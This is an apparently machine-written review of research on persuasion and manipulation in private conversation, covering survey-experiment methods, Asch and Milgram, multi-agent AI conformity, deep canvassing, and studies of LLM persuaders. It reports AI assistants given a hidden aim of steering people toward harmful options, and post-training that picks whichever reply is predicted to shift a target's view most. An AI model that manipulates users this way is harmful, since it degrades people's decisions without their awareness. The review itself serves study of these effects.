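# Persuasion and Manipulation in One-to-One Conversation, Including with AI Systems

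## What persuasion and manipulation are, and how experiments measure them

Persuasion means changing someone's belief, attitude or action through communication. Much of it happens in private between two people, as when a doctor urges a patient to give up smoking, a canvasser argues with a voter on the doorstep, or a daughter talks her father out of driving at night. The persuader is the party trying to influence someone, and the target is the person they are trying to influence. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits the target's judgement, for example through deception, emotional pressure or a hidden aim. Philosophers rarely studied manipulation in its own right until recently, and they still do not agree on a definition.

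In the past few years, machines have begun to persuade people too. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text to produce replies in conversation. The simplest way to make one persuasive is to give it an instruction, called a prompt, to argue for a given position. Developers can also use post-training, which is further training after the initial round, to give a model a certain behaviour. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tried two methods of post-training for persuasion. In one, the model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the other, the system generated at least 12 possible replies at every turn, a second model predicted how far each would shift the target's view,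 and the system sent the reply with the largest predicted shift.

### Two ways of changing a mind

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) provide a widely used set of definitions in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through irresistible incentives, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion, which the target can at least in theory resist, is either rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

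In this usage, manipulation is one form of persuasion. Other writers use "persuasion" only for the respectable form. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. Most experiments use the broad sense, since they count any change in a person's answers as persuasion, whatever caused it.

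A person can make the same request through rational persuasion or manipulation. Suppose Maya wants her brother Tom to give £20 a month to a flood-relief charity, and Tom says money is tight. "They publish their accounts," she replies, "and you can cancel whenever you like. Have a look before you decide." Tom can check both claims and still refuse, so this is rational persuasion. Now suppose she says instead, "Everyone else in the family signed up weeks ago. Mum cried when she heard you hadn't." In fact nobody else has signed up, and their mother knows nothing about it. Tom may give the same £20, but he would be acting on a false belief and guilt he has no reason to feel.

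The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an account that helps explain what is wrong with the second reply. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards that they can fail to meet. A belief fails if it is false, and an emotion fails if it does not suit the situation. Attention can also fail, by dwelling on something that hardly matters to the choice. On this view, manipulating people means trying to make their mental states fail in such ways, and Maya's lie does this in two ways.

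Nagging is hard to explain on this account. A parent who buys a teenager a new phone to end weeks of pleading has no false beliefs about the phone, the teenager or the pleading. Noggle's 2025 version, the "mistake account", covers such cases by adding a second kind of mistake, acting against one's better judgement. He argues that manipulative pressure works when the target gives in despite knowing better. The parent may not fit this description, because buying the phone to end the pleading might be a sensible decision.

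### Cases on which the definitions disagree

Suppose Maya had said only, "You spent more than that on lunch yesterday," and it was true. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) treats guilt-tripping someone into a charitable donation as a typical case of manipulation, on the view that manipulation targets emotions and bypasses rational deliberation. On Noggle's account, whether Maya's remark is manipulative depends on how much guilt is warranted. Tom may be right to feel guilty if he really ought to give, but excessive guilt would make it manipulation.

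A third view defines manipulation as hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly refers to influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. Tom knows exactly what Maya is doing, so her remark is not manipulation by this definition. Hiddenness does seem to matter in practice, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were persuaded less when a notice disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent. But this finding helps the definition only slightly. It is still a poor definition because peer pressure, nagging and most guilt trips are obvious, and ordinary speakers call all of them manipulative.

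Other disputed cases come from medicine and public health:

- **Framing.** Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when the surgeon describes it as having a 90% survival rate than when she describes it as having a 10% fatality rate. Both statements are true. Defenders of such "nudges" point out that the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a crowded subway car, where some bumping is inevitable but nobody may use that as an excuse to shove a rival out of the door.
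- **Graphic warnings.** Pictures of diseased lungs can put people off smoking without telling them anything new. If every non-rational influence were manipulative, these would be too, and few people think so.
- **Honest mistakes.** A persuader may pass on a bad argument that she believes to be good. Some philosophers hold that a manipulator must regard the reason as bad, while others hold that it only has to be bad.

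Honest mistakes are hard to classify when the speaker is a language model, because it is unclear what it would take for a model to regard its own argument as bad. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by describing only the output and its likely effect on the reader, not what the model knows or intends.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. A single conversation can easily contain both, which is one reason most researchers begin with the simpler question of how much the target's beliefs or behavior changed.

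### The standard experiment

The usual tool is a survey experiment, which is an experiment inside a questionnaire. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a typical one to compare AI systems with human persuaders. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They first rated their agreement with a UK policy on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly assigned each person to either a text conversation with a persuader or a control conversation with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted two to ten turns, with a median length of 14 minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the policy again, and the researchers compared the groups' average ratings.

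Random assignment allows researchers to draw conclusions about cause. People who choose to argue about taxation with a chatbot probably differ from people who do not, so simply comparing the two groups would mix those differences with the effect of the argument. When chance alone decides who gets which conversation, any later difference between the groups reflects the effect of the conversation plus random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains.

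People's answers drift a little when they face the same question twice, and a pleasant chat about anything might leave them more agreeable. The control conversation shows how much answers change without any persuasion, so that researchers can subtract that change.

The size of a measured effect depends on the control, so an effect measured against one-sided reading material is not comparable with one measured against small talk. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the comparison group read information cards that argued for one side instead of chatting, so the study measured what a conversation with the model added to one-sided reading material. The cards about health supplements were unusually effective, which may be partly why the model looked weaker on that topic than on finance or public policy.

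### Reading the numbers

In a made-up example, both groups start with an average of 50 out of 100. The control group averages 51 after a chat about gardening, and the treated group averages 60 after a persuasive conversation.

Effect = (60 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 9 percentage points (pp)

In real studies the two groups rarely start at exactly the same average, so researchers adjust statistically for each person's first rating.

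Because not every study uses a 0–100 scale, researchers compare results by dividing each effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the SD here is 25 points, the nine-point effect is 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36 SD. If people's answers were closer together, with an SD of 15 points, the same effect would be 0.6 SD. A large effect in SDs can therefore mean that people's answers moved a long way, or that they did not differ much to begin with.

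Nearly every study also uses the terms "95% confidence interval" and "preregistration". A 95% confidence interval is a range, such as 7 to 11 points around an estimate of 9, produced by a method that captures the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Preregistration means that researchers put their hypotheses and planned analysis on record before collecting data, which makes it harder to search afterwards for the comparison with the most striking result.

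The figure of nine percentage points is an average, so it doesn't mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides. Every treated person might have moved by nine points, or a quarter of them might have moved by 36 and the rest not at all. Simon compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

The average change in opinion can give a different impression from the number of people who change sides. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot argue openly against participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD, coincidentally the same as in the made-up example, which came to about half a point on a five-point scale. The researchers then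 treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot, counting neutral answers as votes against. On that measure, the conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. Because the same effect can look small or large, it is worth checking which measure a study uses.

Dropouts can also distort the comparison. If a pushy persuader irritates some people so much that they leave before the second rating, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. In the four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left before the second rating, and in two of them the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the result under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people, and AI was still more persuasive.

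### What the design cannot show by itself

Sound reasons and tricks can both produce a shift of nine points, so researchers who want to study manipulation need more than a measure of the shift. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues in the model's replies, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, separately from any change in the participants. They called the change "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy, because honest arguments may have caused some of it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead gave some assistants a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and compared them with an assistant that had no such aim.

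Participants may not mean what they answer. Someone who has just spent ten minutes reading arguments for rent control can guess what the researchers hope to see, and may answer accordingly. A control group that chats about gardening does not solve this, because its participants get no such hint. The evidence on these "demand effects" is fairly reassuring. *Demand effects in survey experiments* (2019) describes repeats of five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants, some of whom learned what the researchers expected to find. The information did not alter the results, and even payments for giving the expected answer had no consistent effect. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the wider literature and also judge the likely impact to be limited. Still, the 2019 experiments predate today's chatbots, and politeness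 towards a conversation partner may work differently from deference to a researcher. A better check is to ask participants again months later, when they have less reason to keep up a polite answer.

Measuring how long a change lasts requires a follow-up survey, because the standard design takes its second rating within minutes. A rating on a scale is also not the same as a vote, a purchase or a donation, so some studies add a small real choice, such as whether to give away part of a £1 bonus.

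Finally, the researchers arrange the conversations and pay people to have them. As Velez and colleagues point out, these experiments estimate how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation takes place. A survey experiment cannot measure how often people have such conversations without being paid.

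## Whether being alone with one person makes people easier to influence

In the standard persuasion experiment, the target is alone with the persuader, as most people are when they talk to a chatbot. This may make people easier to influence. Salespeople like to talk to customers in private, and police interrogators question suspects away from their family and friends.

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether being alone with a persuader makes people easier to influence, whether the persuader is a human or an AI. In such a test, the same persuader would present the same arguments to some people in private and to others in front of onlookers, then everyone would give their opinion in confidence. In the contest that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between AI and human persuaders, for example, every conversation had one persuader and one target. Itzchakov and DeMarree (2022),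 in *Attitudes in an interpersonal context*, note that psychologists have mostly studied fixed messages, such as adverts and speeches, and have neglected how attitudes change when people interact. Most of the answer therefore has to be inferred from experiments on groups.

Those experiments suggest that the effect of privacy depends on whose side other people would have taken had they been present. People are easier to influence in private when others would have supported them or corrected the persuader, and harder to influence when a majority would have backed the persuader.

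### Social impact theory

The best-known attempt to put such effects into a formula is social impact theory, which the psychologist Bibb Latané published in 1981. According to the theory, the pressure that other people exert depends on their strength (meaning status, power or ability), their immediacy (closeness in space or time) and their number. Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, write this as I = f(SIN), where the three factors multiply one another. If strength and immediacy stay the same, the formula becomes:

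I = sNᵗ, with 0 < t < 1

Here I is the impact on one target, N is the number of people exerting influence, and s is the impact that a single person would have in that situation. Because t is less than 1, each extra person adds less than the one before. The opposite happens when several targets face the same source, because they share the impact. If N is now the number of targets, the impact on each is:

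I = sN⁻ᵗ

Suppose t is 0.5, so Nᵗ is the square root of N. If Maya makes her case for the flood-relief charity to Tom alone, the impact on him is s. If she makes the same speech to Tom and three cousins, the impact on each of them is s ÷ √4, or half as much. If the cousins instead join her in trying to persuade Tom, the impact on him is s × √4, or twice as much as from Maya alone. Tom is therefore under more pressure in a private conversation than as one of several listeners, but less than when several people try to persuade him.

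The formula also implies that a persuader with enough time would have more total impact by talking to people separately. Talking to four listeners together has a total impact of 4 × s/2 = 2s, while four private conversations have a total impact of 4s.

The evidence for the first formula is fairly good. Latané and Wolf reanalysed an experiment in which 154 high school students made a judgement after hearing one to seven confederates (people secretly working for the experimenter) give a wrong answer. The curve I = 14N^0.46 fitted the results well, so a single confederate swayed about 14% of answers. In a field study at Ohio State University, 1,008 people signed a questionnaire about local newspapers that already carried up to 12 signatures. When the signatures all favoured one answer, the curve I = 24N^0.38 described how many people followed them. The theory predicts the general shape of these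 curves, but researchers have to estimate s and t separately for each situation.

The second formula matters more for private conversation, but the evidence for it is less relevant. Much of the evidence Latané reviewed concerns behaviour such as tipping in restaurants, helping in emergencies and working in groups. People may well tip less when they share the bill, but that is weak evidence about whether they are harder to argue out of an opinion when others are listening.

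Latané and Wolf also say that the theory does not predict when influence will occur, how the content of a message matters, or whether someone who changes their answer in public has changed their mind in private. One person with a good argument could easily have more effect than four people without one.

### Majorities and allies

The classic evidence on majorities comes from *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Asch asked groups of seven to nine male students which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one in each group were confederates, who unanimously chose an obviously wrong line on 12 of the 18 trials. People working alone make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time. The 123 real participants went along with the wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices, although about a quarter of them never did.

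Asch then varied the number of confederates who opposed the participant.

| Number of opponents | Participants' wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 6 | 35.2% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 9 | 35.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

A lone opponent had almost no effect on Asch's students. Latané and Wolf admit that this fits poorly with social impact theory, which predicts that the first person should have the largest impact. They suggest that these students trusted their own eyes enough to yield only under considerable pressure. The younger students in the later experiment, who presumably had less confidence, gave in to a single opponent more often.

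When one other person in the room gave correct answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. Errors fell to 9% even when a dissenter chose a worse line than the majority did, apparently because he had broken the unanimity.

Asch also took the ally away partway through. In one version, the ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, and participants began to conform about as often as if they had never had an ally. In another, he made an excuse and left. Errors rose less, so some of the benefit lasted after he had gone. People who have already talked an issue over with a friend may keep some of that protection in a private conversation, though Asch tested this only with judgments of line length.

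Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments suggest the opposite. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram explains that an experimenter told each participant to act as a "teacher" in what was supposedly a study of memory, and to punish a "learner" with electric shocks of up to 450 volts, which the participant believed were real. In the baseline version, the learner was in another room, so the participant was more or less alone with the experimenter. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) reports that 25 of 40 participants in this version continued to the maximum shock.

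Milgram then added two confederates who posed as fellow teachers. When they defied the experimenter, only 4 of 40 participants gave the maximum shock (Milgram, 1965, *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*). When the confederates urged the participant to obey, 29 of 40 did so, only slightly more than at baseline. Haslam and colleagues found a similar asymmetry across 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants. Group pressure to disobey was one of eight factors that reliably changed the result, but group pressure to obey was not.

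Asch's lone opponent and Milgram's lone experimenter had very different effects. The opponent was a fellow student who named a line and gave no reasons, while the experimenter had the standing of a scientist and kept telling the participant to go on. A private conversation has neither a majority to add pressure nor defiant peers to make refusal easier, so being alone is more worrying when the persuader resembles Milgram's experimenter than when the persuader resembles Asch's student. Neither study settles what happens when someone argues about politics or money, since Asch's confederates offered no arguments and Milgram measured obedience to orders, not beliefs.

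### One AI or several

AI makes one part of the question easier to test, because researchers can present the same arguments through any number of apparent speakers. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 participants discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same in every condition, with the groups of three or five agents taking turns to present them.

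When the agents disagreed with the participant, three of them were more persuasive than one. On a six-point scale, participants moved an average of 0.51 points towards three agents' position and 0.16 points away from a single agent's. Five agents did not have a significantly larger effect than one, contrary to the simple version of social impact theory. Song and colleagues suspect that five opponents felt like too much pressure and that some participants pushed back.

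Pressure to agree may explain why the number of agents mattered. Participants who faced several opposing agents reported more of it than those who faced one, but they did not find the agents more informative. One participant compared the agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". Some of the pressure may have come from a separate host agent that ran every conversation and, according to two participants, pointed out that the other agents agreed with one another. The study is small, but it is the closest thing to a direct test of one AI against several, and the single AI was less persuasive.

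Does the same hold when people want a correct answer instead of an opinion? *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) asked 260 people in Japan to make 50 predictions each, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After a first guess, participants saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. Each AI was a simple prediction model that was right 70% of the time, and a language model put its reasons into words. The number of AIs made little difference on average, but whether they agreed made a large difference. The table shows how often people switched to the answer given by the AI, or by the majority of the AIs, after first disagreeing with it.

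| Prediction | One AI | Three AIs, unanimous | Three AIs, one dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 84% | 44% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 56% | 28% |
| Dating | 43% | 63% | 35% |

In all three tasks, a single AI influenced people less than a unanimous panel but more than a divided one. This probably explains why the number of AIs seemed not to matter, since panels were sometimes unanimous and sometimes divided. The pattern also held for bad advice. When participants had made a correct income prediction and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their answer 49% of the time with one AI, 21% with a unanimous panel and 60% when one AI on the panel dissented.

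These figures need some caution. Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the AIs agreed, and AIs are more likely to agree on easy cases, so part of the difference may come from the cases themselves. The participants also read advice rather than having a conversation.

Asch's participants made fewer errors when they faced one opponent (3.6%) than when they had an ally against a larger majority (roughly 9%), whereas a single AI had more influence than a divided panel. One possible reason for the difference is that people guessing a stranger's income can't see the right answer for themselves, as Asch's students could, so a second opinion is more useful to them.

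In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied allies in actual conversation. Each of the 127 participants discussed one factual question and one question of values in a group chat with three AI agents. On the factual question, opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant, and least when one opposed the participant and the other two agreed with the participant. The differences were smaller and less consistent on the question of values.

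Some participants, however, dismissed the supportive AI agents as "yes-men" and trusted the dissenter more. Lee and Lee had no condition with a single agent, so their experiment shows the value of allies in a group but doesn't measure what happens without the group.

Other findings are weaker. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants rated an AI as more persuasive when they saw it persuade a second AI than when they saw it fail to. But neither version differed significantly from the control condition, and rating an AI as persuasive is different from being persuaded by it. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) notes that research on whether people conform to groups of robots is inconsistent.

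### The audience

An audience can change what people say without changing what they think. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished normative influence, which comes from wanting to meet other people's expectations, from informational influence, which comes from treating their opinions as evidence. Psychologists still use this distinction. Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's line task with some participants answering face to face and others answering anonymously from behind partitions. Some participants also wrote down their own judgement before they heard anyone else's. Anonymity and written commitment each reduced conformity, but some people still went along with the group when they were anonymous, presumably because they thought it might be right.

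A more recent experiment suggests how often people agree aloud without agreeing privately. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave participants in Russia a series of moral dilemmas on a video call. In one condition, six confederates gave answers that most people would reject, and the participant then answered aloud and filled in a private form. The two answers differed in 56% of cases. In the other conditions, the participant heard a single "AI", which was really a set of recordings that a confederate played. The spoken and written answers differed in only 2.6% of cases when the AI gave reasons, and 0.8% when it did not.

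Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and changed their minds more deeply. The first claim is hard to assess because the paper's conformity score counts closeness to the control group's answers as conformity, even though that group was not influenced. The second is plausible but does not follow from the forms alone, since people who ignored the AI would also give the same answer twice. The conditions also differed in the number of speakers and whether they were human. The forms do show that people often said one thing in front of six others and wrote another a moment later, but rarely did so with the AI.

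People also resist changing their minds in public because they want to seem consistent. *Secret conversation opportunities facilitate minority influence in virtual groups* (Swaab, Phillips and Schaerer, 2016) cites earlier research on this as one reason majorities rarely adopt a minority's view. If Tom has spent years telling his friends that charities waste money, Maya will find it easier to convince him otherwise when they aren't listening. But if his friends all give to charity, she might do better with them in the room. Privacy therefore tends to help a persuader whose view is unpopular with the target's friends, but it tends to be a hindrance if they share that view.

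In their own experiments, Swaab and colleagues studied privacy inside a group. They told some participants in simulated online team discussions that team members could send each other secret messages. Participants who held the majority view were then more motivated to consider the minority's arguments, as long as these contained information nobody else had mentioned. The option to send secret messages seems to have worked by making the majority feel less powerful. In another experiment, with live groups, it also led to better decisions.

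These experiments are good evidence that private channels can weaken a majority's control over a discussion, but only indirect evidence about one-to-one persuasion. They tested the effect of allowing secret conversations and did not compare the same argument made in private and in public.

Privacy does not remove social pressure entirely, because the persuader is still there. Itzchakov and DeMarree describe a 1973 experiment in which people who expected to meet someone with different opinions shifted their own opinions towards that person's before the meeting. Later work suggests that this happens mainly when people know the other person's view and have not already committed to their own. It is often unclear whether they have changed their minds or are only being polite.

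Itzchakov and DeMarree argue that what matters is whether the target feels psychologically safe, meaning accepted and able to speak openly without fear of rejection. People who feel safe tend to be less defensive and more willing to consider other views, and they may change their minds even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In the review's opening example, a woman complaining about her manager to an attentive friend gradually realises that the real problem is her own loss of motivation.

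A private conversation may help people feel safe enough to consider other views, but safety doesn't depend only on privacy. People can feel psychologically safe in a work team, and they usually don't in a private meeting with an angry boss. An overt attempt to persuade someone can also feel like a threat to their freedom to hold their own view, and people sometimes respond by defending that view more strongly. Being more open doesn't necessarily make someone easier to mislead, because a person who feels safe may think about the issue more carefully.

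### Nobody to correct the persuader

Maya could not have told Tom her lie about the family in front of their mother, who would have known it was false. The most obvious advantage of privacy to a dishonest persuader is that nobody else is there to correct a lie. Social impact theory does not cover this advantage, because one person who knows the facts can matter more than several who do not.

Little experimental evidence shows how large the advantage is. One version of Milgram's obedience experiment comes close. Partway through, two experimenters gave opposite instructions, one telling the participant to continue and the other to stop. According to Haslam and colleagues, 4 of 20 participants went on to the maximum shock, compared with 25 of 40 when a single experimenter was in charge. But the second experimenter had as much authority as the first, and a friend or relative who objects to a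 persuader's claims may have less influence.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a small study of 83 people who talked to AI chatbots. Of those whose chatbots always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those whose chatbots were balanced. This fits the idea that a conversation has more influence when people hear only one side. But the balanced chatbots also argued less against the participant, so the study cannot separate the benefit of hearing a correction from the effect of hearing fewer opposing arguments. To do that, researchers would need to keep the persuader's messages the same and vary only whether a third party replied to them.

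## What a two-way conversation adds to a written message

Suppose Maya had put her case for the flood-relief charity in a letter. She might have spent a page on how carefully the charity spends its money, when Tom's main worry is his own bank balance. In conversation she would hear about that worry and could suggest £5 a month instead of £20. She could correct him if he wrongly believed he had to sign up for a year, and she would notice if his attention wandered. She could also ask whether anyone had ever helped him out of trouble, so that some of the reasons for giving came from Tom himself.

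Conversation also has drawbacks for a persuader. Tom might raise an objection that Maya can't answer, or become more attached to his view by defending it aloud. Talking therefore may not work better than writing, and experiments have had mixed results. In the largest, a conversation with an AI was roughly one and a half times as persuasive as a short message from the same AI. Two smaller studies found no clear difference.

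### Deep canvassing

Much of the evidence on human persuaders comes from deep canvassing, in which campaigners talk to voters for about ten minutes, ask about their experiences and tell stories of their own, without criticising anything the voters say. According to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, the journal *Science* retracted an early study of the method in May 2015, and one of the study's authors said he could not defend his work because the original data no longer existed.

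Broockman and Kalla (2016) nevertheless went ahead with a new experiment in Miami, on prejudice against transgender people. Their 56 canvassers knocked on doors unannounced and followed a script:

1. The canvasser tells the voter that they may have to vote on whether to repeal a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and asks what they think.
2. The canvasser shows a video with arguments on both sides and explains what "transgender" means.
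3. The canvasser asks the voter to describe a time when other people judged them negatively for being different.
4. The canvasser encourages the voter to see that experience as a window into the lives of transgender people.
5. The canvasser asks whether the conversation has changed the voter's mind, and how.

The canvassers reached 501 voters. They had this conversation with about half of them and talked to the rest about recycling. Broockman and Kalla had recruited the voters by post for what looked like a general opinion survey, so that the voters wouldn't connect it with the visits. They repeated the survey several times after the visits.

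The conversations made voters about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a "feeling thermometer", a scale for rating how positively people feel about a group. For comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. In the first two follow-up surveys, the two groups supported the anti-discrimination law equally. Once the survey explained the word "transgender", voters who had discussed the issue were 0.36 points more supportive than the recycling group on a seven-point scale. Broockman and Kalla suspect that many people in the recycling group had not known what the word meant.

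The script had so many parts that this experiment could not show which mattered. In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) tried to separate the effects of these parts in three further field experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the full conversation of one experiment, on unauthorized immigrants, canvassers and voters exchanged stories about immigrants they knew and about times when someone had shown them compassion. The canvassers also corrected common misconceptions and gave arguments for more welcoming policies. A shorter version left out only the stories. The other two experiments returned to prejudice against transgender people, and in one of these some canvassers showed voters a video of a transgender woman's story instead of exchanging stories with them.

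| Topic | What the conversation included | Average length | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | Exchange of stories, plus arguments | 11 minutes | 0.08 SD |
| Immigrants | Arguments only | 5 minutes | 0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Transgender people | Exchange of stories and a video story, plus arguments | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 SD |
| Transgender people | Video story only, plus arguments | 7.7 minutes | 0.08 SD |
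| Transgender people | Exchange of stories by phone, plus arguments | 6.6 minutes | 0.04 SD |

These effects are small partly because the averages include people who answered the door but would not talk. Among those who gave their opinion, the full conversation about immigrants had an estimated effect of 0.12 SD.

Without stories, the immigration conversation had no detectable effect, even though canvassers could still respond to voters' concerns and correct voters' mistakes, so the chance to reply was evidently not enough by itself. The version with stories was also about six minutes longer, and the extra time could explain the different results. Kalla and Broockman doubt this because the longer conversation in the video experiment worked no better than the shorter one. They also point out that adding arguments to the short version to match the length would have introduced another difference.

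The video results suggest that voters do not need to tell their own stories. Voters told them in 69% of conversations when canvassers asked for them and in only 12% when canvassers relied on the video, yet the effects were about the same. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference, but Kalla and Broockman (2023) reached a similar conclusion when they tested the storytelling techniques separately in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* Their evidence favours "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question.

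*Listen for a change?*, by Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, tested whether listening well to people makes them easier to persuade. According to The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025), 1,485 Americans had ten-minute video conversations with trained canvassers about unauthorized immigration. The researchers separately randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story and whether the canvasser listened especially attentively. Good listening increased trust and made people less defensive, but it did not make the conversations more persuasive. Roni Porat, one of the researchers, says in a press release from the British Friends of the Hebrew University, *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025), that listening may do less to change minds than people had thought.

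These experiments are good evidence for telling stories, but Maya could also tell a story in a letter. Because they all compared one conversation with another, they don't show what a conversation adds to a written message.

### AI conversations and written text

Language models make it much easier to compare talking with writing, because the same model can do both. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues had some UK participants read a 200-word persuasive message and had others discuss the issue with the model that wrote it. Messages by OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 pp, and conversations with it added another 2.9 pp. For the larger GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 pp and 3.6 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues give these advantages as 41% and 52%. (The GPT-4o figures actually work out at 48%, perhaps because they come from separate statistical models.)

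The conversations also seem to have held people's attention. Participants had to take only two turns to be paid, but across the study they averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no such advantage. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another, with 1,819, on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion in one of four ways:

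- a single generic message
- a single message adapted to the participant's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview".

Motivational interviewing is a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. The interviewer asks questions and reflects the answers back, instead of making a case that people may feel they have to resist. Here the model had instructions not to introduce new arguments.

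The first three methods had similar effects and the fourth, motivational interviewing, was often the weakest, although Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the methods would become more persuasive in the order listed. Motivational interviewing had no significant effect in the immigration experiment. The methods that worked shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that models were less persuasive when told to use deep canvassing than when told simply to "Be as persuasive as you can". The doorstep experiments measured different attitudes and waited days or months before asking about them, so the results don't contradict each other. A model also has no life experiences of its own to share. Still, both AI studies suggest that drawing out people's own thoughts persuades them less than giving them new ones.

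Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, added human persuaders to the comparison. Some US participants talked about immigration with GPT-4o. Others talked with a fellow participant who held the opposite view and would earn a $1 bonus for persuading them, and a third group read a text. In all three groups, the aim was to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale, using the same ten arguments, five for each side. The text included all ten word for word, while the AI and the human persuaders could choose which to use.

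Opinions moved furthest towards the middle among the people who read the text, followed by those who talked to the AI. The change among people who talked to another person was smaller and not statistically significant. None of the differences between the three groups was significant either. This experiment had no untreated control group, so some of the movement might have happened anyway. Walter excluded people who started in the middle, and people chosen for holding a definite view tend to give slightly milder answers when asked again.

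Participants enjoyed talking to the AI most and felt that it best addressed their individual concerns, the advantages one would expect of a conversation. But neither enjoyment nor feeling that their concerns were addressed reliably predicted a change of opinion once Walter accounted for how much people said they had learned and how much they trusted the source. These results are correlations, and people may say they learned something because they have changed their minds.

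### Replying to a particular belief

Conversation did much better in a study of new conspiracy theories. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants explained in their own words what they thought had happened. A model condensed each explanation into a single statement, and the participant rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100.

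Half of the participants then talked for at least five rounds with one of Google's Gemini models, which tried to talk them out of the theory. A quarter read a list of 15 sourced facts about the event. The remaining quarter debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions. The table shows how much more the persuasive conversation reduced belief than each alternative did among participants who initially held a conspiratorial view.

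| Event | Participants | Compared with cats and dogs | Compared with list of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump attack | 472 | 7.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Kirk killing | 1,042 | 7.5 points | 6.5 points |

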